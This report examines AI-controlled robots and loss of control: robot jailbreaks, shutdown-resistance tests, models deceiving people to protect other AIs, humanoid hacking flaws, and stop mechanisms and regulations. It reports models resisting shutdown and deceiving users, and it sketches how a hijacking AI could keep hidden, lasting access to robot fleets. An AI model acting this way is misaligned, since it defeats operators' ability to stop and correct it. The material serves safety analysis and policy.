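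*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports tests on a range of AI-controlled robots. The robots readily refused openly malicious commands, such as an order to hit somebody, but the researchers could still defeat the safeguards. Barez describes individual cases and gives no rates, so the tests show that refusals are unreliable but not how often they fail.

These refusals seem to conflict with the 5% to 10% refusal rates in SafeAgentBench. Newer models may refuse more often. The commands also differ. An order to hit a person is obviously harmful, whereas a household task may be dangerous only because of where an object is. If the difference in commands is the main reason, training models to refuse more kinds of violent language would do little to prevent ordinary accidents.

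According to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the defences that Robey and colleagues propose include explicit rules in the system prompt, checks at several stages of a robot's control system, and training on safety data. The shutdown experiments suggest that models may not follow such rules reliably, but the proposal does not depend on them alone.

### Physical safety and developers' own tests

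*Open questions in physical AI safety* distinguishes action safety, such as avoiding collisions and excessive force, from decision safety, which means choosing the right action for the situation. For example, a robot that places a soft toy on a hot stove has made an unsafe decision, even if its movements are safe.

A robot can also finish its task and still be unsafe. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, cites a simulated test in which robot models with success rates above 90% behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of attempts at tabletop tasks. In a set of kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. In another test, agents told to avoid obstacles still moved them in most attempts, apparently because they treated finishing the task as their only aim. This explanation involves no survival drive and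 resembles the task-based explanation of shutdown resistance. The survey also mentions that researchers stopped testing a frontier model on a real robot after the model's unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

Google DeepMind has published several tests of decision safety. One of them, ASIMOV-2.0, measures how well models judge the risk of injury in written scenarios and videos, and how well they respect a particular robot's physical limits, such as how much force it may use. The injury scenarios draw on real accident records (*Gemini Robotics 1.5*, 2025). According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major frontier model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the physical limits at least 30% of the time when it had to combine them with physics and camera images.

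*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, found that models performed differently on text than on images and video. Small models and models given less computing time typically did worse. This is a problem for robots, which depend on cameras and often have to react quickly with a small on-board computer.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model follows safety instructions and detects people much better than the previous version. The model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google's scores are useful for comparing versions, but the company designed both the model and the tests.

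Google released another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, at the same time. Parada explains that it measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. These behaviors are relevant to control because a robot that asks for help gives people a chance to intervene. But a model could stop perfectly whenever somebody is nearby and still resist being switched off in the middle of a task, like the model in Palisade's experiment.

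Ordinary chatbot tests do not fill this gap. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for ER 2 reports that the model complies with the company's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, but those policies are about harmful text.

### Misbehaviour planned over time

Many loss-of-control scenarios involve an AI that hides a harmful aim through weeks of ordinary work and waits for a good opportunity. None of these robot experiments tested for that behaviour. The robot dog responded to a button press in front of it, and the household agents responded to instructions or hazards that researchers supplied. Gong and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that systematic studies of misalignment in robots run by foundation models "remain underexplored". Alt and colleagues note that most research on the vulnerabilities of such robots concerns unreliable behaviour or deliberate misuse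 by people.

The closest recent evidence comes from software. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an entry in its record of AI incidents, describes research at two University of California campuses in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to stop them from shutting down other AI systems, without being told to do so. Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026) reports that models defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. Trying to finish the assigned task does not easily explain this behaviour, because the task was to delete the other model.

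If models behaved this way in a robot fleet, an operator could not safely rely on one AI system to switch off another. But the study involved no robots, and protecting another model during a test is far from pursuing a hidden plan for weeks.

Longer experiments would also have to account for models that suspect they are being tested. DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply at once. The figure was 89% among failures that occurred despite an instruction to allow shutdown. A big, labelled red button might raise the same suspicion. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may resist shutdown more than it would in ordinary use. A model that was hiding a plan, however, would have reason to behave well until it believed that nobody was testing it.

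## Security audits of humanoid robots

In these experiments, researchers had connected the models to the robots they controlled. An AI system could also try to break into other people's robots, as in RAND's hijacking scenario. Security researchers have repeatedly gained full control of humanoids sold to the public, and nearly all the humanoids they compromised were made by Unitree. There appears to be no public record of anyone maliciously taking over a fleet of humanoids.

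### The attack surface of a humanoid

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider could interfere with it. A humanoid has a large one because it combines cameras, microphones, motors and several computers with links to outside servers. It also works in shops, hospitals and other places where strangers can walk up to it.

| Way in | Normal purpose | Robots that one flaw could affect |
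|---|---|---|
| Radio links | Setting up or steering a robot from nearby | Those in range, or more if the intrusion spreads |
| Remote servers and apps | Monitoring and commanding robots over the internet | All that connect to the service |
| Software updates | Correcting faults and adding abilities | All that install the update |
| Suppliers | Providing parts and software to the maker | All that contain the product, including other makers' robots |
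| Sensors | Detecting people and objects | Those that see or hear the false signal |
| AI model | Deciding what to do | All that run the model, in similar circumstances |
| Physical access | Repairs and charging | One at a time |

*SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) reviewed 89 studies and sorted 39 documented attacks and 35 defences into seven layers: the physical body, sensing, data processing, the middleware that passes messages between programs, decision-making, applications, and interaction with people. The attacks clustered at the boundaries between layers, such as where a sensor signal becomes data that another program relies on. Only a few of the studies followed an attack from one layer into the next. Researchers had tested several defences against false sensor signals but few against manipulation through speech or social behaviour.

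Surve and colleagues also scored three robots (SoftBank's Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility's Digit) by comparing their defences with the known attacks. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. They are useful for comparing robots, but a robot with many recognised defences can still have a serious undiscovered flaw.

The June 2026 survey by Gong and colleagues covers 96 papers on robots run by foundation models. It divides the subject into four layers: the model, the robot itself, the outside services and suppliers that support it, and the effects on society and regulation. A problem can start in one layer and cause harm in another. If somebody tampered with a model before a manufacturer installed it, the robot could move dangerously even if the robot's own software was sound. An intruder in a cloud service could feed the model false information without tampering with the model or the robot.

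iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes how the security company VicOne demonstrated a problem with sensors and models at a 2026 conference in Taiwan. VicOne had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher put a printed leaflet in front of the picture, the dog raised its fists instead, although nobody had broken into its software. Because VicOne trained the model for the demonstration, the result is weak evidence about how commercial robots would react.

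A public database of security flaws that opened on 2 December 2026 gives a rough idea of which routes of attack are most common. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, built it with help from VicOne. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), of the 1,134 flaws the group assessed, an intruder could exploit 897 over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. These proportions partly reflect where researchers look. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, only about half had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software.

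### Flaws that researchers reported in 2025

In April 2025, a report described a remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog that owners did not know about. Security researcher Andreas Makris was among those who found it. According to Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, an outsider could have located Go1 robots around the world and watched live video from any that were online. If the owner had kept the default password, the outsider could also have taken full control. The service reached the robots over the internet, so an attack would not have needed to spread from one robot to another.

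Some reports called the service a backdoor, which implies that somebody built it for secret access, while Unitree called it a vulnerability. In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company said hackers had illegally obtained a management key for another company's cloud service. An intruder could have used the access in the same way whether or not Unitree intended it.

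On 20 September 2025, Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to set up Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone within radio range could use it to gain complete access to the robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* called this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. According to *CVE-2025-35027*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the dogs and humanoids shared the flaw because Unitree develops their software from the same original code.

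Makris and Finisterre warned that one infected robot could infect others nearby without human help. They inferred this from the access the flaw gave, but their published demonstration only restarted a robot. They first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon.

The same two researchers and Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, audited the data that the G1 sends to outside servers. Their paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), reports that the robot contacted servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. In a ten-minute recording, the messages the researchers could read contained battery levels, joint temperatures and forces, the robot's orientation and its software status.

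The audit calls the G1 a covert surveillance device, but its evidence is incomplete. The robot had cameras and microphones, and software that could send their output elsewhere, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could not confirm that it was sending sound or pictures. The messages they read would total only about 1.3 megabytes a day. They also measured roughly a megabit a second on the robot's main outside connection, enough for compressed video, and did not explain the difference.

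Some later accounts left out this uncertainty. A caption in Recorded Future's overview states as a finding that the G1 was transmitting audio and video. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* is more cautious, saying the audit concluded that people could exploit the robot for espionage. Unitree's statement of 29 September mentioned "network-related issues" only in general terms.

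The audit's second experiment may matter more for loss of control. The researchers ran an AI security agent on the G1's own computer, and it mapped the robot's outside connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's servers. An attempt to log in anonymously failed, and the researchers stopped before trying anything stronger. Alias Robotics makes the agent, so it has an interest in showing that it works. Still, the experiment suggests that an AI could use a hijacked robot without moving it, as a computer already connected to a network inside somebody's building.

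According to Recorded Future, another demonstration, at the GEEKCon security conference in Shanghai, indicated that intruders could hijack robots by voice or short-range radio and then spread to nearby robots, including ones not in use. This account is second-hand and does not include the researchers' names, the number of robots involved or any response from a manufacturer, so it is weaker evidence than the published audits.

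### Flaws that researchers reported in 2026

On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid sold separately from the standard model. Each flaw gave an attacker full control of the computer that moves the robot. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an attacker could exploit one from a nearby network and the other from within Bluetooth range. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect other Unitree robots.

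Laflamme tested whether an intrusion could spread, but only between two G1 robots in one room. In July, before he published, Unitree blocked the exact method he used in this test by adding a missing ownership check to its cloud service. It is less certain whether the software on the robots themselves has been fixed. The Hacker News could not identify a corrected version in August. Modern Robotics & A.I. wrote in December that an update released on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked it.

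Unitree handled this case much better than the Bluetooth flaw of 2025. Laflamme praised its security team for responding quickly, and the company paid $6,700 in rewards for the work. But new flaws have continued to appear. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed one in the Go2 robot dog with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Nobody was known to have exploited it.

Serious flaws also affect Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, an American robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Spain's national cybersecurity agency published a warning after three Spanish researchers found that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could steer it and watch its cameras without logging in. Another flaw let an intruder on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. The agency knew of no fix.

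That last flaw comes closest to loss of control. Most of the other findings show that an outsider could command a robot, but not whether the owner could override those commands. If an intruder can also lock the owner out, people need another way to stop the robot, such as removing its battery.

### Why central updates may matter more than Bluetooth

Bluetooth flaws make striking demonstrations because an intruder standing near a robot can take it over, but their short range limits the harm. Suppose a maker has 20,000 robots, five at each of 4,000 sites. An infection that spreads over Bluetooth could go from one robot to the other four at its site, but reaching the whole fleet would take 4,000 separate break-ins unless people moved infected robots between sites. Rental robots do move between sites, so an infection could spread further among them. A single malicious update could reach every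 robot that installed it, at any site.

AgiBot and Unitree supply most new humanoids, so an intruder who controlled both companies' update systems could reach most of the humanoids shipped recently. The number would be lower in practice because some robots are offline and some owners delay updates.

To send a malicious update, an intruder would normally have to break into the maker's systems and get past the checks that robots run before installing new software. In February 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) recorded a weakness in how Unitree protects its updates. The weakness appeared to affect all Unitree products, but at the time there was no publicly known way to use it to install a fake update without the owner noticing. It therefore removed some of the protection but did not by itself give anyone control of the fleet.

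Robot vacuums show how many machines a flaw in a central service can expose. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) describes how someone with one Shark vacuum's digital credentials could command others in the same cloud region. The researcher who found the flaw took control only of vacuums he had bought, but in 24 hours of watching one region he saw about 674,000 that appeared to have the command feature involved. That is more than 12 times the number of humanoids shipped from January 2025 through September 2026.

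Central control also made the flaw easy to repair. The researcher reported it in March, and by 20 July the company had fixed it on its own servers, so owners didn't have to install anything. Unitree's July change to its cloud service worked the same way. Giving up central connections would remove one way for intruders to reach many robots at once, but it would also deprive makers of their fastest way to protect those robots.

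### Access that the maker already has

Unlike an intruder, a robot's maker usually has permission to send software to the robots it has sold. A government may be able to order the maker to hand over data or change the product. Fixing security flaws does not prevent this, because the update system is working as intended.

The US government cited both kinds of access as reasons for restricting new foreign-made robots in July 2026. The FCC, the US communications regulator, warned in a fact sheet (2026) that hostile actors could use the robots for surveillance or "remotely commandeer" them. ClearanceJobs' *FCC Blocks New Foreign Made Robots Over Security Risks* (2026) quotes another warning that foreign suppliers might withhold updates or alter what a robot can do. China accused the United States of protectionism, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China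 over national security* (2026).

None of the audits shows that China has ordered a maker to take over its customers' robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues make the narrower claim that Chinese law could give the state access to data on servers in China. American makers have much the same technical power over their robots, since they also need to update them.

Under the restrictions, owners can keep using foreign robots they have already bought, and a temporary waiver lets many approved models continue to receive remote updates. The waiver expires on 1 January 2029 unless the regulator extends it, according to Taft's *Robotics and Power Equipment Manufacturers Face Expanded FCC National Security Review Requirements*. If updates stopped then, makers would have less control over the robots, but newly found flaws might go unfixed.

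A misaligned AI, like a government, could misuse authorised access. If a robot maker used an AI system to write, test and release its updates, that system could change the whole fleet without breaking into anything. An audit that covers only outside attacks would miss this risk. The maker would need to know which updates the system could release without a person's approval.

### What the audits leave uncertain

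Almost all public findings about humanoids concern one company, Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. The number of known flaws in a maker's robots therefore depends heavily on how many researchers can buy one. The G1 audit describes the robot's security as the most mature its researchers had seen in commercial robotics, which suggests that less closely examined robots could be worse.

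AgiBot ships more humanoids than Unitree, but far less is publicly known about the security of its robots. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, AgiBot promises to publish a security advisory when it releases a fix. UBTECH promises in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to acknowledge a report within five working days, but says it has no permanent reward programme. Such policies make it easier for researchers to report flaws, but they do not replace independent audits.

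Researchers test robots in their own possession, since breaking into other people's would usually be illegal. A robot in a laboratory may be easier to reach than one on an isolated factory network, but more secure than one in a shop whose owner never installs updates. The tests show what an intruder could do to a particular model and version, but not how many robots in use are exposed.

There is even less evidence that intrusions can spread between robots. Makris and Finisterre predicted it, Laflamme showed it with two robots in one room, and this report has only a brief second-hand account of the Shanghai demonstration. An outbreak across a city would depend on how often robots come close to one another, how long they stay in range, and how many run the same unpatched software. Nobody has published measurements of these factors for humanoids.

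In 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on humanoids outside the laboratory. In May 2026, Recorded Future treated a major incident involving AI-controlled machines as still to come, but almost certain within the next decade. Recorded Future sells information about security threats, so it benefits when companies take them seriously.

People have hijacked robots simpler than humanoids. Recorded Future mentions a hacker who made Ecovacs robot vacuums shout obscenities and racial slurs. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the US government, in justifying its restrictions, cited someone who remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, possibly as many as 7,000. The law firm does not say this person meant harm. The incident shows that one person can reach many home robots, but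 it is not evidence of a malicious takeover of a humanoid fleet.

A quiet intrusion might never become public. Makris warned that malicious software on a Unitree robot could copy data and block new updates without the owner knowing. If the robot kept doing its job, the owner would have little reason to look for the software. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against large, disruptive attacks than against hidden access.

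### What an intruding AI would still need

An intruder with full access to a robot's computer can run programs on it, but needs one that can do useful work. The robot's own software can usually handle balance and walking, but finding a particular room or replacing a part requires a capable model, and even the best language models still often fail at such tasks.

That model would probably have to run outside the robot, because the G1 computer that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined has 8 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the most capable models. Until robots carry more powerful computers, an intruding AI would depend on a network connection that the owner could cut.

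A hijacked fleet would also run out of power within a working day unless the robots could charge themselves or one another. An AI that needed them for months would have to find a way to repair them too.

An AI could put off both problems by leaving the robots to do their normal work. Their owners would keep charging and repairing them, without knowing that somebody else could take control. This hidden access could last until a maker found the flaw or an owner replaced the robot's software, and its value to the AI would grow as the robots became more capable.

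Disabling robots requires much less than using them. An intruder who can make a robot restart or refuse commands needs no skill at handling objects, no powerful model and no supply of electricity. In 2026 a mass shutdown would mostly interrupt performances, research and a few thousand industrial jobs. If robots later maintained power stations and people had lost the skills to do so, the same attack could cut off electricity to millions of people. The attack would also endanger an AI that depended on those power stations.

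## Safeguards and rules for robot fleets

A robot maker can limit the harm from a hijacked or misbehaving robot by restricting what it can do, controlling who can send it instructions and making it easy to stop. In a RAND paper that describes hijacked robots as insiders, Vermeer and colleagues arrange such safeguards in three layers.

The bottom layer is safe design. A robot should work safely around people, and its software should cope with damage and programming errors. If the robot breaks down, it should go somewhere it can safely wait, such as a set corner of a room. The middle layer is security, which includes locks and seals against tampering and protection against hacking. The top layer consists of laws that make manufacturers liable, set compulsory standards, and ban the riskiest uses or combinations of features.

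Each layer relies on the others. A software speed limit works only as long as security keeps intruders from changing it. Vermeer and colleagues point out that safe design depends mainly on companies being responsible, so the law has to deal with companies that aren't.

### Six measures and what they would protect

The reply that AI has no body contains three claims: AI needs people to act for it, it needs people to maintain its hardware, and it cannot stop people from switching it off. The table compares these claims with six of RAND's example measures. RAND does not assess the measures individually, so most entries in the other columns are inferences.

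| Measure | Claim it supports | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed, reach and force | Acting | Slower work and lighter loads | An update removes a limit set in software |
| Software updates only by wire | Acting | Delays in fixing urgent flaws | The maker's own update is malicious |
| Authorised human override | Switching off | Staff who are always available | An intruder steals the access or locks the staff out |
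| Safe-shutdown mode | Switching off | Extra equipment and needless stops | The software that carries it out is faulty or hostile |
| Keep-out zones | Switching off, and upkeep at some sites | No robot labour in the zones | The robot ignores the signal |
| No general AI in robot controllers | Acting and upkeep | Less adaptable robots | A general AI gives orders to a simpler controller |

RAND suggests making gardening robots slow and giving care robots a weak grip. Hardware limits are harder to remove than software limits, because no update can make a small motor stronger. But even a slow, weak robot can press a switch or pull out a cable, so limits on force do more to prevent injuries than to prevent sabotage.

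The rule on updates would let a robot accept new software only while it was at rest and connected to an authorised charging station. This would stop intruders from changing the software by radio and prevent an update from going wrong while the robot was carrying something. But the station would still deliver any update the maker had approved, including a malicious one. Humanoids run only a few hours per charge, so most of a busy fleet could install such an update within a day.

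Vermeer and colleagues compare the human override to air traffic control. Authorised people would use an encrypted radio link to steer a robot away from danger, and robots would ignore almost all other wireless signals. This restriction could rule out designs in which a large model on a server sends movement commands to the robot, unless the server counted as an authorised source. Makers might respond by putting the model on the robot. They could then no longer cut the model off remotely, and the robot would carry the on-board computing power that worries RAND most.

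Keep-out zones would use radio emitters to warn robots away from vulnerable places. Covering power stations and data centres would do the most to keep AI dependent on people, because an AI would have to maintain both to keep running. However, robots could save a lot of labour at these sites, and Chinese state-owned companies have already ordered humanoids for both. The emitters would also create a new weakness, since someone with a fake emitter could keep useful robots out of a hospital.

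The ban on general AI would limit robots to narrow AI, specialised for navigation and particular tasks. A general AI could help to create this software but would need direct human authorisation to build or download a controller. The industry is moving towards general models, which can already operate several kinds of robot. If the ban applied only to the controller, a general model could still supervise a specialised one, an arrangement that worked better than direct control in Berman and colleagues' kitchen tests.

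Few of the measures keep AI dependent on people for upkeep. A safe, secure and obedient robot that repairs power stations reduces this dependence as much as a dangerous one does. RAND comes closest to addressing this by suggesting a ban on fully autonomous operations that make and deliver hazardous materials, if their benefits do not justify the extreme risks. To preserve the dependence more widely, governments would have to keep people in jobs that machines could do, and the cost would grow as the machines improved.

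### RAND's case for specialised robots

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND think there are few, if any, ways to restrict robots' abilities in every setting without economic loss, because the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. They therefore prefer restrictions that depend on where the robot works. A robot vacuum should usually need no special permission in a home or office, but it might need extra safeguards on a military base. They would ban it from the Oval Office, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour it would save.

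They also recommend the computer security principle of least functionality, which means giving a system only the functions it needs. A robot that never handles objects should have no arms, and one with a simple job should have a modest computer. Regulators would expect makers to justify anything extra.

This approach might cost less than it seems if, as Lee expects, businesses choose simple machines for most jobs anyway. The cost would be higher for customers, such as people with small homes, who want one robot to do many different jobs.

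Specialisation limits what a hijacker could do with each robot, but it does not stop machines from collectively replacing people. In an economy like the one Binder models, an AI could survive using only specialised machines.

Outright bans also have practical problems. Governments and companies would have to agree that a ban's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, some makers would ignore it, and others would follow its wording but defeat its purpose. Inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines. Vermeer and colleagues make an exception for armed, generally capable robots run by general AI, and would ban all civilian use of them.

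### How to stop a robot that has to balance

An emergency stop can cut power at once, or it can be a controlled stop, in which the machine brings itself to rest and then cuts power. Cutting power at once is usually safe for a factory arm, because brakes hold its joints. A two-legged robot that suddenly loses power is likely to fall, and it could land on the person who pressed the button. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes designing safety systems for machines that can lose their balance as a challenge unique to humanoid robots.

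In a controlled stop, a humanoid might put down its load, step away from people and kneel before cutting power to its motors. When these aims conflict, RAND says the robot should prioritize avoiding people, then avoiding critical infrastructure, and then moving to a safe place to wait for repair.

A humanoid robot takes several seconds to kneel before its power is cut, and its software has to keep working during that time. Faulty or hostile software could use the time to continue what it was doing. A timer can prevent this by cutting the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the robot has knelt. The robot may then fall, but the stop no longer depends on its software.

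The stop signal also has to bypass the AI model. In Palisade's robot dog experiment, the stop button took effect only at the robot's next action, which gave the model a chance to interfere. A separate safety computer that controls motor power and that the model cannot reprogram would remove that chance.

When an operator cuts off a model that runs on a server, the robot's own software has to detect the loss and stop the robot safely. Otherwise, the robot may freeze while holding something heavy. If the model runs on the robot, people need a local stop, such as a button on the robot's back, a handheld radio transmitter or a removable battery. Reaching a button or battery can be dangerous when a strong robot is thrashing. A radio transmitter works from further away but gives intruders another signal to imitate.

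A fleet operator could also set each robot to work only while its safety computer regularly receives permission to continue. The operator could then stop the fleet by sending nothing, even if an intruder blocked all messages to the robots. However, an ordinary network failure would also halt every robot. In a hospital that relied on robots, this could cause worse problems than Waymo's cars caused when they blocked junctions in San Francisco.

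### Standards for robots that could fall

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively and could become unstable without power. According to the proposal sent to ISO members, existing standards are not enough because the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots does not apply in factories. Companies that use two-legged robots therefore bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*.

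Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication in 2028. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, an early version that national members comment on. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, lists it as a planned European standard too. A European standard could eventually give makers a recognised way to show that their robots comply with EU law.

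The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. By Counterpoint's count, fewer than a fifth of new humanoids go to factories and warehouses, so the draft may not cover most of them. It also excludes robots that travel solely under an operator's control, as some teleoperated humanoids do.

Robots in shops and homes come under another standard, ISO 13482. In mid-2026, ISO had a revised version in the final stage of approval, with requirements based on the conditions in which robots and people touch. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that the revision offers no limits, test methods or means of enforcement to deal with the complexities of people and robots working together.

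### The EU's Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but companies that sell machines in the European Union must follow its machinery law. The current text, in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), replaces a directive from 2006. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers, explains that the regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, with no period in which makers can choose between it and the directive.

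EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says the regulation is meant to deal better with autonomous mobile machines and with AI that learns and performs safety functions. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communications equipment, describes a requirement for a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from a mobile machine and safely stop it from a distance. Of these rules, this requirement comes closest to a safeguard against loss of control, but it would help against a misaligned model only if the model could not interfere with the remote stop.

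The regulation also treats cybersecurity as part of safety, under the heading "protection against corruption", as the automation company Festo explains. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* reports that by late 2025, several industry associations had asked the European Commission to postpone these provisions so that they start with the Cyber Resilience Act, a broader EU law that applies in full from 11 December 2027.

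Until July 2026, AI in machinery had to meet overlapping requirements from the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act. Under an amendment, it now has to meet only the machinery rules, which must provide an equivalent level of protection, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, adds that the European Commission will write AI safety requirements for machinery in a further legal act. That act could require, for example, that no AI model can delay or cancel a stop command.

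### American restrictions and bills

In July 2026, the United States introduced restrictions that depend on where a robot is made, regardless of how it behaves (Morgan Lewis, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List*, 2026). They apply to mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), sense their surroundings, connect to a network and use software to move, perceive, collect data or take remote commands. The software can run on the robot or on a server. Some robot vacuums meet this definition, but fixed factory arms do not.

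To count as American, a robot generally must be made in the United States, and for many products American parts must account for more than 65% of component costs. A foreign-made robot can get approval if the Department of War exempts it. The maker must disclose who owns the company, where the robot's parts and software come from and who is responsible for updates, and submit a plan to manufacture in the United States. Makers of American robots don't have to provide this information. None of the required information covers how well people can stop the robot or how its AI model behaves.

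The FCC notice (2026) cites the risk of cyberattacks and supply chains that depend on foreign makers. According to the FCC fact sheet, the federal government may still buy and use the robots.

Several bills would close that gap. The *American Security Robotics Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced in March, would stop the U.S. federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by "foreign entities of concern", according to Cotton's office. An earlier bill, the Humanoid ROBOT Act, would also apply to federal contractors, according to NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*.

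A section of the annual US defence bill would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to adversaries such as China, Russia and Iran (Chen, 2026, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

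The FCC's action has already made part of another proposal, the GUARD Act, redundant. According to the House Select Committee on China's *GUARD Act Endorsements*, the bill would have security agencies review humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries, and would block imports of those they found too risky. The FCC restricted new models from every foreign country without reviewing each one, though it allows exemptions.

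### China's standards and what the rules cover

The trade publication Robot Today calls China's HEIS 2026 the only complete national standard written specifically for humanoids. It says HEIS 2026 certifies the robot's intelligence, while North American rules certify the workplace where the robot is used. Certifying intelligence could help prevent loss of control if it tested whether a robot obeys a stop command in the middle of a task, but not if it tested only how well the robot plans or recognises objects.

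The table compares the purposes of these rules.

| Rules | Accidents | Intrusion | Loss of control to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO drafts | Main purpose | Secondary at most | Indirectly, if they make robots easier to stop |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Main purpose | Yes, as part of safety | Indirectly, through the remote stop |
| FCC restrictions | No | A main purpose | No |
| US bills on government use | No | A main purpose | No |
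| China's HEIS 2026 | Yes | Yes | Depends on how it tests intelligence |

The American measures would limit how many robots China could turn into insiders, but they would do little if an American company's own AI system released a harmful update to the company's fleet. The European rules apply to machines from any country, but they mainly address injuries, and a robot that quietly ignores its operator may not injure anyone for a long time.

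### The safety frameworks of AI developers

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one would require. Together, the 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. None had a separate category for controlling robots. Companies revise these frameworks often, so later versions may differ.

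A company's framework for assessing models could also cover robots indirectly, by counting them among the means a model could use to act autonomously or escape oversight. The company's tests would then have to include a robot, or at least a good simulation of one. The ASIMOV tests that Google DeepMind publishes for its robot models mostly concern physical safety.

The timing of repeat assessments would also matter. A developer that reassesses a model only after further training could miss what the model becomes able to do when a customer connects it to 5,000 humanoids. A contract could require large customers to report such plans, though this would not work for models that anyone can download.

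### Whether robots need special rules

RAND itself provides much of the case against new rules. Vermeer and colleagues think companies could reduce the risks by properly applying established practice for cyber-physical systems (machines that computers control). Factories and power grids already depend on this practice. Separate rules for robots could also duplicate existing ones, as the EU's rules did before the 2026 amendment.

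Robot makers do not yet apply this practice consistently. Only about half of the robot-specific flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database had a confirmed fix. Much of the practice is also designed to keep outsiders out, whereas a misaligned model would already have permission to control the robot. *Embodied AI* adds that current rules are poorly suited to highly autonomous machines that keep learning, because a robot that changes after approval may no longer behave like the one that inspectors tested. Its proposals include compulsory testing and certification, and clearer rules on liability for harm.

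Another objection is that delay would cause deaths and lose money. RAND expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and Waymo's analysis suggests that introducing its cars more slowly would have led to more injuries. Vermeer and colleagues reply that rules cost least while the industry is young, before makers and customers have settled on designs that would be expensive to change. They point to aviation, where dedicated agencies manage risks and help people trust air travel.

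Early rules can also target the wrong technology. A rule written in 2024 for specialised robot models might not have covered the general language models that now operate humanoids. A requirement that people can always stop the robot is less likely to go out of date, because it applies whichever model controls the robot.

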